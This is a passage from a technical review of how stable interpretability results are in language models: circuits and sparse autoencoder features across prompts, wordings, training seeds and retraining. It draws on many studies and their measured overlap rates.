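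Using more data also makes circuits more stable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers rather than language models, removing edges one at a time to find the circuits used to recognise particular classes, such as a breed of dog. For each class, the search was repeated 20 times with samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 images, and the average overlap between circuits rose with each increase in sample size. Circuits from different samples typically had a Jaccard index of 0.6–0.8, and about a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of runs for the same class.

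Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining disagreement as redundancy, meaning that the model has several partly overlapping circuits that can do the same job. That may be true, but agreement rises steadily with sample size, so sampling noise accounts for some of the disagreement.

### Different wording, different circuit

Collecting more prompts works best when there is a single ranking to converge on. Wu and colleagues tested whether there is one by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from different templates. For subject-verb agreement, the templates include "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". In GPT-2 small, the circuits for this task split into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M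 and on other tasks.

They then transferred a circuit between two agreement prompts whose own circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On one prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the incorrect ones. With that prompt's own circuit the margin was 7 points, but with the other prompt's circuit the incorrect forms led by 22. This doesn't quite show that the transferred circuit pushed the model the wrong way, as Wu and colleagues describe it. Edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, which favours the wrong verb form, so a circuit that did nothing could also give a negative margin. The transfer in the other direction worked fairly well, preserving 26 points of a 35-point margin.

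Wu and colleagues argue that because people can phrase a task in endless ways, a complete circuit for it may be unattainable, and steering a known circuit may fail on unfamiliar wording. However, they found that circuits varied less with wording in some small code-writing models, most of which were trained to have few nonzero weights. The two tasks were choosing the right closing quotation mark and continuing a conditional statement. When each circuit contained about 5% of all edges, the mean Jaccard index between circuits for different templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Random circuits of that size would score about 0.03, so the circuits overlapped considerably more than chance would predict.

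The researchers had hoped that sparse weights might force a model to use one circuit for every template. In the closest comparison between a dense and a sparse model, circuits for different templates overlapped no more in the sparse model on either task. This overlap rose as the researchers allowed fewer nonzero weights, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks.

Attribution rankings can also change with the lengths of the numbers in an addition problem. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, scored all of the roughly 79,000 edges in Google's Gemma-2-2b on each type, and compared the rankings using Spearman's $\rho$. At a threshold of 0.6, the types formed about five clusters, and problems with a longer first number fell into different clusters from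 those with a longer second number. Sampling noise would not be expected to produce this pattern. In some cases, moving the longer number from one side to the other also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A correlation over all edges is weak evidence about the top of the ranking, but Sun also found that the top 200 components overlapped heavily within clusters.

The strong effect of templates can be consistent with the Jaccard index of 0.80 under paraphrasing, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits for whole datasets of paraphrased prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging over a dataset can hide differences between wordings as long as the mix of wordings stays similar. Also, nobody ran the paraphrase test on subject-verb agreement, the task with the sharp split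 between templates.

Averaging attribution scores over prompts can hide differences between wordings. Suppose two wordings use entirely different features, and each feature's score is inversely proportional to its rank under that wording. If the prompts are split equally between the wordings, the top 100 features by average score include 50 from each. If the split is 80:20, the top 100 include 80 from one wording and 20 from the other, and share 70 features with the first list. Either list could be perfectly reproducible if its split stayed the same, even though no single prompt uses all 100 features.

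### Faithfulness on single prompts

A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well on average can appear to fail badly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is mostly harmless. Let $Q$ be the change in the model's preference between two answers when the corrupted prompt becomes the clean one. Unfaithfulness compares this change in the circuit and in the full model:

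$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|.$$

For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 as the researchers allowed more edges. This is probably because unfaithfulness is the gap between the circuit's and the full model's changes in preference, divided by the full model's change, which can be very small. If the full model's preference changes by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.021, unfaithfulness is 20 for a gap of only 0.02. If they change by 0.5 and 0.4, unfaithfulness is only 0.2, although the gap is five times as large.

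The data fit this explanation. The worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the full model's preference barely changed. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to grow with the size of that change. Finding a separate circuit for every prompt didn't remove the pattern, so averaging across prompts can't be the main cause. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total change over all prompts by the model's total change, instead of averaging each prompt's ratio.

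They also found that the importance scores are spread over more edges on prompts where the behaviour is weak, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. Division therefore does not account for all of the variation. The weak cases may matter for safety, since a slight tendency can still produce many bad answers when a model is widely used.

Rescaling each prompt's scores before averaging causes the same problem in feature rankings, because a prompt with almost no effect then counts as much as one with a large effect. Averaging raw scores avoids this, but a few extreme prompts can dominate the average, as prompt 3 did for feature B.

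### Features that drop out under paraphrase

An SAE feature can switch off when someone rewords the text, an instability that edges lack. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features that are active on a text stay active on its paraphrases. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and averaged each text's activations over its tokens before encoding them.

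In an SAE with 12,288 features, of which at most 128 can be active at once, common features stayed active 96% of the time and rare features (active on 0.5–5% of activations) 58% of the time. On a larger held-out set of texts, the figure for rare features was 47%. The rate depends heavily on the model. In similar tests, it was about 65% for rare features in Gemma-2-9B and 93% or more in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

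The main cause in GPT-2 was the number of features that the TopK rule keeps. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the average rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the dictionary size changed the rate by at most two points. A small change in wording is enough to push a feature below the cut-off if it was only just above it. In the group closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest away. In one example, a rare feature fell from 128th place, the last kept, to 155th, though the paraphrase preserved the sentence's content. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to keep such features above their closest competitors, which raised the rate on the held-back texts from 47% to 56%, but a similar attempt on Gemma didn't help.

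These results concern activation, not attribution, and how much they affect a ranking depends on the attribution formula. Under zero ablation, an inactive feature scores zero. If a feature has the same effect whenever it is active, but is active on only 47% of phrasings, the standard deviation of its scores is already 1.07 times their mean. But the features most likely to drop out are the most weakly active ones on a text, so their scores are probably small unless the gradient along their direction is large. OpenAI's projection variant ignores the encoder, so a feature dropping out doesn't by itself change its score.

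A feature that responds to a particular word or grammatical form should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word or form, so a drop-out is not always a fault.

### Noise and real differences

Sampling noise and differences between wordings have separate effects on the error in an average score. Suppose that a feature's expected score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that its scores on prompts with the same wording vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $T$ randomly chosen wordings and $m$ prompts for each, the variance of the average is

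$$\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Tm}.$$

Adding prompts to the existing templates reduces only the $\sigma^2$ term. If $\sigma$ equals the mean score and $\tau$ is half of it, five templates with 1,000 prompts each give a standard error of 22% of the mean, nearly all of it due to the choice of templates. Thirty-five prompts, each worded differently, give 19%. A small, varied prompt set can therefore give a better estimate than 5,000 prompts from a few templates.

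A team can check whether its feature lists differ because of sampling noise or because of wording by drawing two separate samples of prompts for each wording and comparing the lists within and between wordings. If all the lists converge as the samples grow, the difference was noise. If lists for the same wording converge but lists for different wordings still differ, the model probably uses different features for them. A team with only one prompt set can still resample it, but that can't introduce wordings the set doesn't contain.

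If the list of features changes because of sampling noise, features far above the cut-off will probably stay on it, while those near the cut-off may not. Using more prompts will settle more of them. If the list changes because the features really differ between wordings, it may be accurate for the prompts that produced it, but it shouldn't be applied to the behaviour in general. A claim about which features cause the behaviour then has to specify the kind of prompt. A monitor needs features from every wording it has to work on, and a claim that the list is complete requires at least the combined list from all the wordings.

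Each prompt in OpenAI's pairs had to produce both aligned and misaligned answers, so any prompt that always led to a misaligned answer was excluded. If the model relies on other features for those prompts, collecting many more pairs in the same way could still leave those features off the list.

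## What changes when the sparse autoencoder is retrained

To compare ranked lists from two separately trained SAEs, a team must first find which feature in the new dictionary, if any, corresponds to each feature in the old one. The results below concern SAE features, not circuit edges, and nearly all describe whole dictionaries rather than ranked lists.

### Matching features between two dictionaries

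Most researchers match features by their decoder directions. For a feature with direction $d_i$ in the first dictionary, they look for the direction $d'_j$ in the second that points most nearly the same way:

$$c_i = \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j).$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If $c_i$ reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, the two features count as matched. The sharing rate is the fraction of features that have a match.

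A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, and the best match among 16,384 random directions would typically reach only 0.14. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this on real dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no feature had a match at 0.7.

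But the threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is also rather lenient. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only about half of a direction's squared length lies along its match. Two features can both match a third and still be perpendicular to each other.

The best-match rule also allows several features to be matched to the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs features one to one to maximize total similarity. The choice of rule makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of features matched under the two rules.

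The other requirements for a match can matter much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also matches the encoder directions, which determine when a feature activates. It counts a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

The proportion of features counted as shared between two SAEs also depends on the similarity threshold. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) paired the features of two TopK SAEs one to one. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58, and 92% were above 0.34. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on several types of SAE. Raising the threshold made every type look less stable but didn't change their order. A comparison between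 SAEs at one threshold is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### How many features two SAEs share

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the output of a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on a block of the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The cosine similarities between paired features fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so the exact threshold for counting a feature as shared probably mattered less here than it can elsewhere.

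They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M to see whether the missing features would appear in other runs. The share of features found in only one SAE fell from 58% with two SAEs to 35% with nine. The decline was slow, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that goes to zero. If that extrapolation is right, some features would appear in only one SAE however many were trained.

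Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature would activate. Features found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one also scored well. One of these, which scored 0.87 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside words. Someone reading the first feature's description would have no reason to suspect that another training run had missed it.

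The 30% figure describes one kind of SAE on one model, and other set-ups give very different numbers. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the sharing rate fell when the dictionary had more features and when more features could be active at once. Lim and colleagues also found the second effect. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other SAEs. On Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. In the 256 case most features never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

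*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports the lowest sharing rates between seeds, at 1.1–3.9% on models including Gemma 3 and Llama. Short training is a more plausible cause than the study's matching rule, since sharing rates start out very low and rise as training continues. The study matched two features only if each was the other's nearest neighbour, but this is unlikely to explain such low rates because one-to-one matching changed the results little elsewhere.

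All these rates may also somewhat overstate how stable the features are. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, and Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the features easier to match. A team that retrains an SAE from scratch might well shuffle the data differently.

### How often each feature comes back

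One retraining gives a yes or no for each feature, which can't distinguish a feature that nearly always returns from one that returned by luck. This is why Gerasimov and colleagues trained so many SAEs. They took one of their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}.$$

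The statistic $\hat{p}_i$ estimates the probability that feature $i$ will reappear in a new training run, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. A feature counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05.

The average was about 0.75, which is also the average sharing rate between two of these SAEs. Few features were near that average. Roughly half were stable, 8–10% were unstable, and relatively few lay in the middle. Many features are therefore practically certain to come back and a smaller group is practically certain not to, so the average does not mean that each feature has a one-in-four chance of disappearing.

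Unstable features typically activate on fragments of spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones typically activate on phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

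Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by switching features off in bulk and measuring the damage. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and tend to be weaker, so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features barely affected how well the SAE reconstructed activations, and had only a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers fed the reconstruction back into the model. Removing a quarter as many stable features did substantially more damage on both measures.

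This is reassuring for anyone who uses an SAE to describe what a model does on ordinary text, but less so for safety work, because the test averages over such text. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 could contribute almost nothing to that average and still be the main cause of a rare misbehaviour. The test also sampled features at random from each group, so it doesn't show whether most of the features at the top of an attribution ranking are stable.

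Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, yet many features still got descriptions that predicted their activations well. Reappearance is therefore better evidence than a convincing description that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### Why training runs disagree

In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose attribute these changes to the shape of the training loss. If a loss is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. The SAE loss isn't convex. Suppose a good dictionary has directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and a copy of it has the indices of those two features swapped. Both have the same loss. If the loss were convex, the dictionary halfway between them would have a loss at least as low. But in that dictionary both directions are $(d_1+d_2)/2$,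 so the SAE can no longer represent the two features separately.

Swapped feature numbers are harmless, because matching features between runs undoes the swaps. But a non-convex loss can also have many minima that are about equally low and contain different features. The seed determines where training starts, and therefore which minimum it reaches. Even so, Paulo and Belrose say one might have expected the minima to share more features than they did.

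Different features can do equally well partly because concepts can be divided up in many ways. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a general feature often splits into several specific ones. For example, a feature for words starting with L might be replaced by separate features for "lion", "lamp" and so on. These splits may differ between training runs.

Song and colleagues studied this using artificial data with known true features. In one experiment, the data contained 80 true features and the SAE could learn 160. The learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with those from another run. Because the SAE had more capacity than it needed, several learned features could represent the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. In another experiment, there were 800 true features and the SAE could learn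 only 80. Agreement with the true features was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60, because the SAE didn't have the capacity to recover all the true features.

Real language has a few very common concepts and many rare ones, so the same dictionary can have too much room for some and too little for others. Song and colleagues found the expected pattern in Pythia-160M, where matched pairs of the most frequently active features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. This is a problem for safety researchers if the misbehaviours they care about depend on rare features.

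### A two-dimensional example

Even with the right amount of room, there may be several equally good sets of directions for the same part of activation space. Suppose that part is a plane, and the current activation is the point $(3, 1)$. One training run learns feature P with direction $(1, 0)$ and feature Q with direction $(0, 1)$. Another run learns R and S, which point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. (Each dictionary also has features for the opposite directions, so that it can reach the whole plane with positive coefficients.)

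Each dictionary reconstructs the point exactly with two active features. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, and the loss gradient is $g = (-1, 0)$. The first-order attribution scores, $-f_j\,(g \cdot d_j)$, are as follows.

| Run | Feature | Direction | Activation strength | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Q | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | R | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 2 |
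| 2 | S | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |

The scores add up to 3 in both runs, because both dictionaries describe the same activation and the same gradient. But in the first run one feature has the whole score, and in the second it is divided between two. A researcher with the first dictionary would report a single feature responsible for the behaviour, while a researcher with the second would report two, neither of which is specific to the behaviour. Any other rotation of the axes would reconstruct the point just as well.

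P and R have a cosine of 0.71, so they would barely count as a match, although R is equally close to Q. Rotating the axes in a plane can never push the best match below that, but in larger subspaces it easily can. If two runs chose random sets of axes for a 100-dimensional subspace, a feature's best cosine would typically be below 0.3, and nearly every feature would look as if it had disappeared.

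Sparsity can favour one dictionary over the other. Suppose the two coordinates stand for concepts that seldom occur together, so that most activations look like $(3, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. P alone can reconstruct $(3, 0)$ with a strength of 3, whereas the second dictionary needs both R and S at 2.12 each, a total of 4.24. A penalty on total strength, as in ReLU SAEs, therefore favours the first dictionary. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so when it can activate more features than it needs, the difference in total strength doesn't favour either dictionary. This would explain why TopK SAEs often share fewer features across training runs than ReLU SAEs do, and why they share even fewer when more features are allowed to be active.

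### Evidence from real dictionaries

If unstable features arise in this way, their individual directions should change from run to run while the subspace they span stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues tested both predictions. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE also worked about as well on another.

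Another experiment used artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly every time. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane itself was recognisable across runs.

The results for GPT-2 are less clear-cut than those for the artificial case. GPT-2's unstable features have an effective rank (a count of dimensions that gives less weight to the weaker ones) of 59–65% of the full space, or about 450–500 of 768 dimensions. For stable features, the figure is about 80%. Two sets of directions that each fill so much of the space will overlap a good deal anyway. The evidence shows that seed-dependent choices of axes can produce instability like that in GPT-2, but Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

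The example of P and R also raises the possibility that some *stable* features may match only because another run is bound to have some direction nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched features activate. The median correlation between the activations of a feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest feature in the other dictionary. So most matches seem genuine, at least in that the features respond to the same tokens. Testing whether removing matched features also has the same effect on the model requires a separate experiment, of the kind in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026).

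### When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

Some theorems in sparse coding guarantee a unique answer under certain conditions. Song and colleagues adapt one of these theorems for TopK SAEs. It requires the dictionary to meet the *spark condition*, meaning that no two different combinations of at most $K$ features produce the same activation. Any two dictionaries that meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data must be identical except for the order and scale of their features.

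No real SAE comes close to these conditions. The GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. As for variety, the theorem uses a set of $K\binom{M}{K}^2$ examples for a dictionary of $M$ features. With $M = 16{,}384$ and $K = 64$, that is more than $10^{360}$. (The number is sufficient, not necessary, so the theorem doesn't rule out uniqueness with less data.)

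*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can activate different features on the same input and still satisfy the same bound on reconstruction error. Attribution scores that depend on activation strengths would then differ, even though the decoder directions are the same.

### Choosing a more consistent type of SAE

The type of SAE is the easiest thing to change. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK, one of these types, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $K$.

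| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among SAEs with about 60 active features, the ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but reconstructs worst. A ReLU SAE with 91 active features reconstructs roughly as well as a TopK SAE with 32 and is still more stable, but it uses almost three times as many active features. A researcher can therefore gain stability by accepting either less accurate reconstruction or less sparsity.

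Song and colleagues reach a different verdict on which type is best. They measure consistency by pairing the $M$ features of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the absolute cosines:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The name stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. Of seven types trained on Pythia-160M, TopK and a close relative scored highest, at about 0.80 for TopK, ahead of the ReLU SAE. They conclude that high consistency is achievable with the right choices.

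Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair of features has a cosine of 0.8, or that 80% of pairs are identical and the rest unrelated, so it can't be read as the percentage of features shared. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many rarely active features with poor matches, which pull down an average over the whole dictionary. They also tuned each SAE type to maximise its PW-MCC, which the other studies didn't do. But Paulo and Belrose found more sharing among ReLU SAEs than TopK ones on GPT-2, so a researcher shouldn't assume that TopK is more stable.

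PW-MCC does at least track similarity in meaning between features. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

### More training and more data

Longer training makes features more stable, but the gains shrink. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion training tokens. The share of stable features was still rising, but more and more slowly.

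The usual signs that training has finished appear long before agreement between seeds stops improving. For *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for over 1,000 epochs. The average best-match cosine ended at 0.73, which is less impressive than it sounds because random dictionaries would score about 0.30 in this model's 128 dimensions.

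Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap when they varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a type of TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and more data did not consistently improve results on several tests of how useful the features were.

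Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with the reference. The rate rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. A developer who validates an SAE by its reconstruction, or by how well its features support some task, learns very little about whether another run would produce the same features.

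At 5 million tokens, 67% of features already had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, but few of these pairs were similar enough to count as matches. The similarity requirement matters because paired features can respond to different things. In one pair with a similarity of 0.4–0.6, one feature was described as responding to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

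Even these sharing rates may overstate how many features SAEs trained from different seeds would share. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same initial weights.

More data can't solve the whole problem, as Ghosh and colleagues also show with a theorem. They prove that the features of two SAEs will converge as data increase, provided that training finds the best solution and that there is only one. More data improve the estimate of the loss but don't remove ties like the one between P, Q and R, S, so the second condition can still fail.

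### Constraining the weights

Another approach restricts the solutions that training can reach. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, about 90% of the penalised SAE's features died. With 40 active features per token, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live features and the penalised one had 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with only about 1,500 features would do much the same, but they didn't test one.

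They also report that steering worked more often with the penalty, on 13.0% of attempts instead of 6.3%. They sampled 300 features from each SAE, but left out 115 from the penalised one because those didn't get a valid description. Counting all 115 as failures would lower its success rate to 8.0%.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the encoder instead. If an activation consists of exactly one feature, $x = c\,d_j$, an encoder with direction $w_j$ and no bias recovers the right strength $c$ only if $w_j \cdot d_j = 1$. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and for many features the product ends up near zero. *Aligned Training* builds the constraint into the SAE for every feature. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this generally improved reconstruction, almost eliminated dead features, and made the dictionaries agree better across seeds. It is the only one of these methods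 that seems to have no drawback, though nobody has shown that it works on larger models. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) instead constrains the features to a fixed order.

Some apparent gains in consistency come from starting every training run in the same place. Archetypal SAEs, which tie each feature to points in the training data, were introduced as a more stable design. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces the improvement to the fact that every run starts from the same clusters of data points. An ordinary TopK SAE that started from those clusters was more stable than the archetypal one, on both a vision model and Pythia-160M. Runs with the same starting point tend to end up close together, so their agreement doesn't show that the data determined the features. Researchers should be careful with Google's original Gemma Scope collection, the predecessor of *Gemma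 Scope 2*, for the same reason. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

### Pooling several dictionaries

A team that can train several SAEs can also combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They started a new SAE from the 16,384 most reliable features and trained it briefly, on about two million tokens. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations almost as well.

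The pooled SAE did slightly better than an ordinary one on two standard benchmarks and slightly worse on two others, but most of these differences are probably noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much such scores vary when the same benchmark is rerun on the same SAE, and recommends against using the two benchmarks on which the pooled SAE did worse. Given that variation, only the improvement in how well descriptions predict activations (from 0.82 to 0.85) is large enough to take seriously.

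During the brief training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. This suggests that the less reproducible directions are useful for reconstruction, and that a dictionary made only of reliable features would reconstruct less accurately.

Pooling requires several training runs, which takes a lot of compute for an SAE with millions of features. Predicting which features will reappear takes less. Lim and colleagues did this with six statistics from a single run, such as how often and how strongly a feature is active. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier gave the stable one the higher score 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable, because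 a crowded region seems to offer more ways to choose the axes.

Training the classifier requires several SAEs, but they don't have to come from the model it will be used on. A classifier trained on SAEs from Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2. A team could use such a classifier to flag doubtful features in a ranked list before basing an argument on the list.

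### Retraining the language model

Retraining the language model changes what the SAE describes. The new model has its own internal coordinates, so even a method that always produced the same dictionary for a given model would produce different directions for the new one.

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, compares nine Pythia-70M models trained with different seeds. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed the other models' activations badly, and at most layers it did worse than guessing the average activation. When McCann rotated each model's activations to line up with those of the model the SAE was trained on, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked random.

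McCann's conclusion that the models share the same features up to a rotation rests on weak evidence. Random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94–98% in the same test, so a high score after rotation may show only that the overall spread of the activations lines up. McCann also reports that decoder directions from different models have an average best cosine of over 0.9 before any rotation. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, that figure should be around 0.2. It may be so high because the SAEs started from the same initial weights and didn't move far.

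Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that found similar SAE feature spaces across language models, especially in the middle layers. But similarity between whole feature spaces doesn't establish that any particular feature has a counterpart in another model.

If a developer's claim concerns one deployed model, the relevant check is to train a second SAE on that same model. If the claim is that models trained in a certain way generally develop a "toxic persona" feature, SAEs trained on a single model can't support it. The developer would have to train several language models, find the features in each, and match them by the texts that activate them, since feature directions aren't comparable across models.

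## Whether the highest-ranked features recur across training runs

Sharing rates for a whole dictionary don't show how stable a ranked feature set is, because the set contains only the highest-scoring features. In seven of the ten language models Delisle and Tan tested, the most important features had matches in other training runs less often than the average feature did. This contradicts the expectation that if a language model depends heavily on some direction, every SAE trained on that model should have to learn it.

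### The top 50 and the whole dictionary

Delisle and Tan studied GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. For most of these models, they trained five TopK SAEs from different seeds on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, using activations from the middle of the model. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and up to 64 could be active on a token. They ranked the features by zero ablation on held-out articles and checked which of the top 50 had a match in another run, using the usual cosine threshold of 0.7.

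The table gives sharing rates for nine of the models. Its second column shows how much of the activations' variance lies along their first principal component (PC1), the direction along which they vary most.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Whole dictionary | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 10% | 6% | 39% | 62% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 10% | 5.5% | 46% | 60% |
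| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 68% | 39.5% | 63% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 20% | 6% | 53% | 69% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 20% | 4% | 56% | 72% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49% | 23% | 13% | 49% | 64% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47% | 30% | 47.5% | 58% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 100% | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 98% | 92% | 90% | 84% |

In Qwen, GPT-2 and the three larger Pythia models, only 4–13% of the top 50 features recur in a second run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. The paper's introduction gives a narrower range of 5–11% for the top 50. A typical second run is therefore missing about 44 to 48 of the top 50 features, whereas it would be missing 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. In the two Gemma models, the top features are much more reproducible than the rest. Llama-3.1-70B, with only two seeds, falls in between, at 38% for the top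 50 and 56% for the dictionary.

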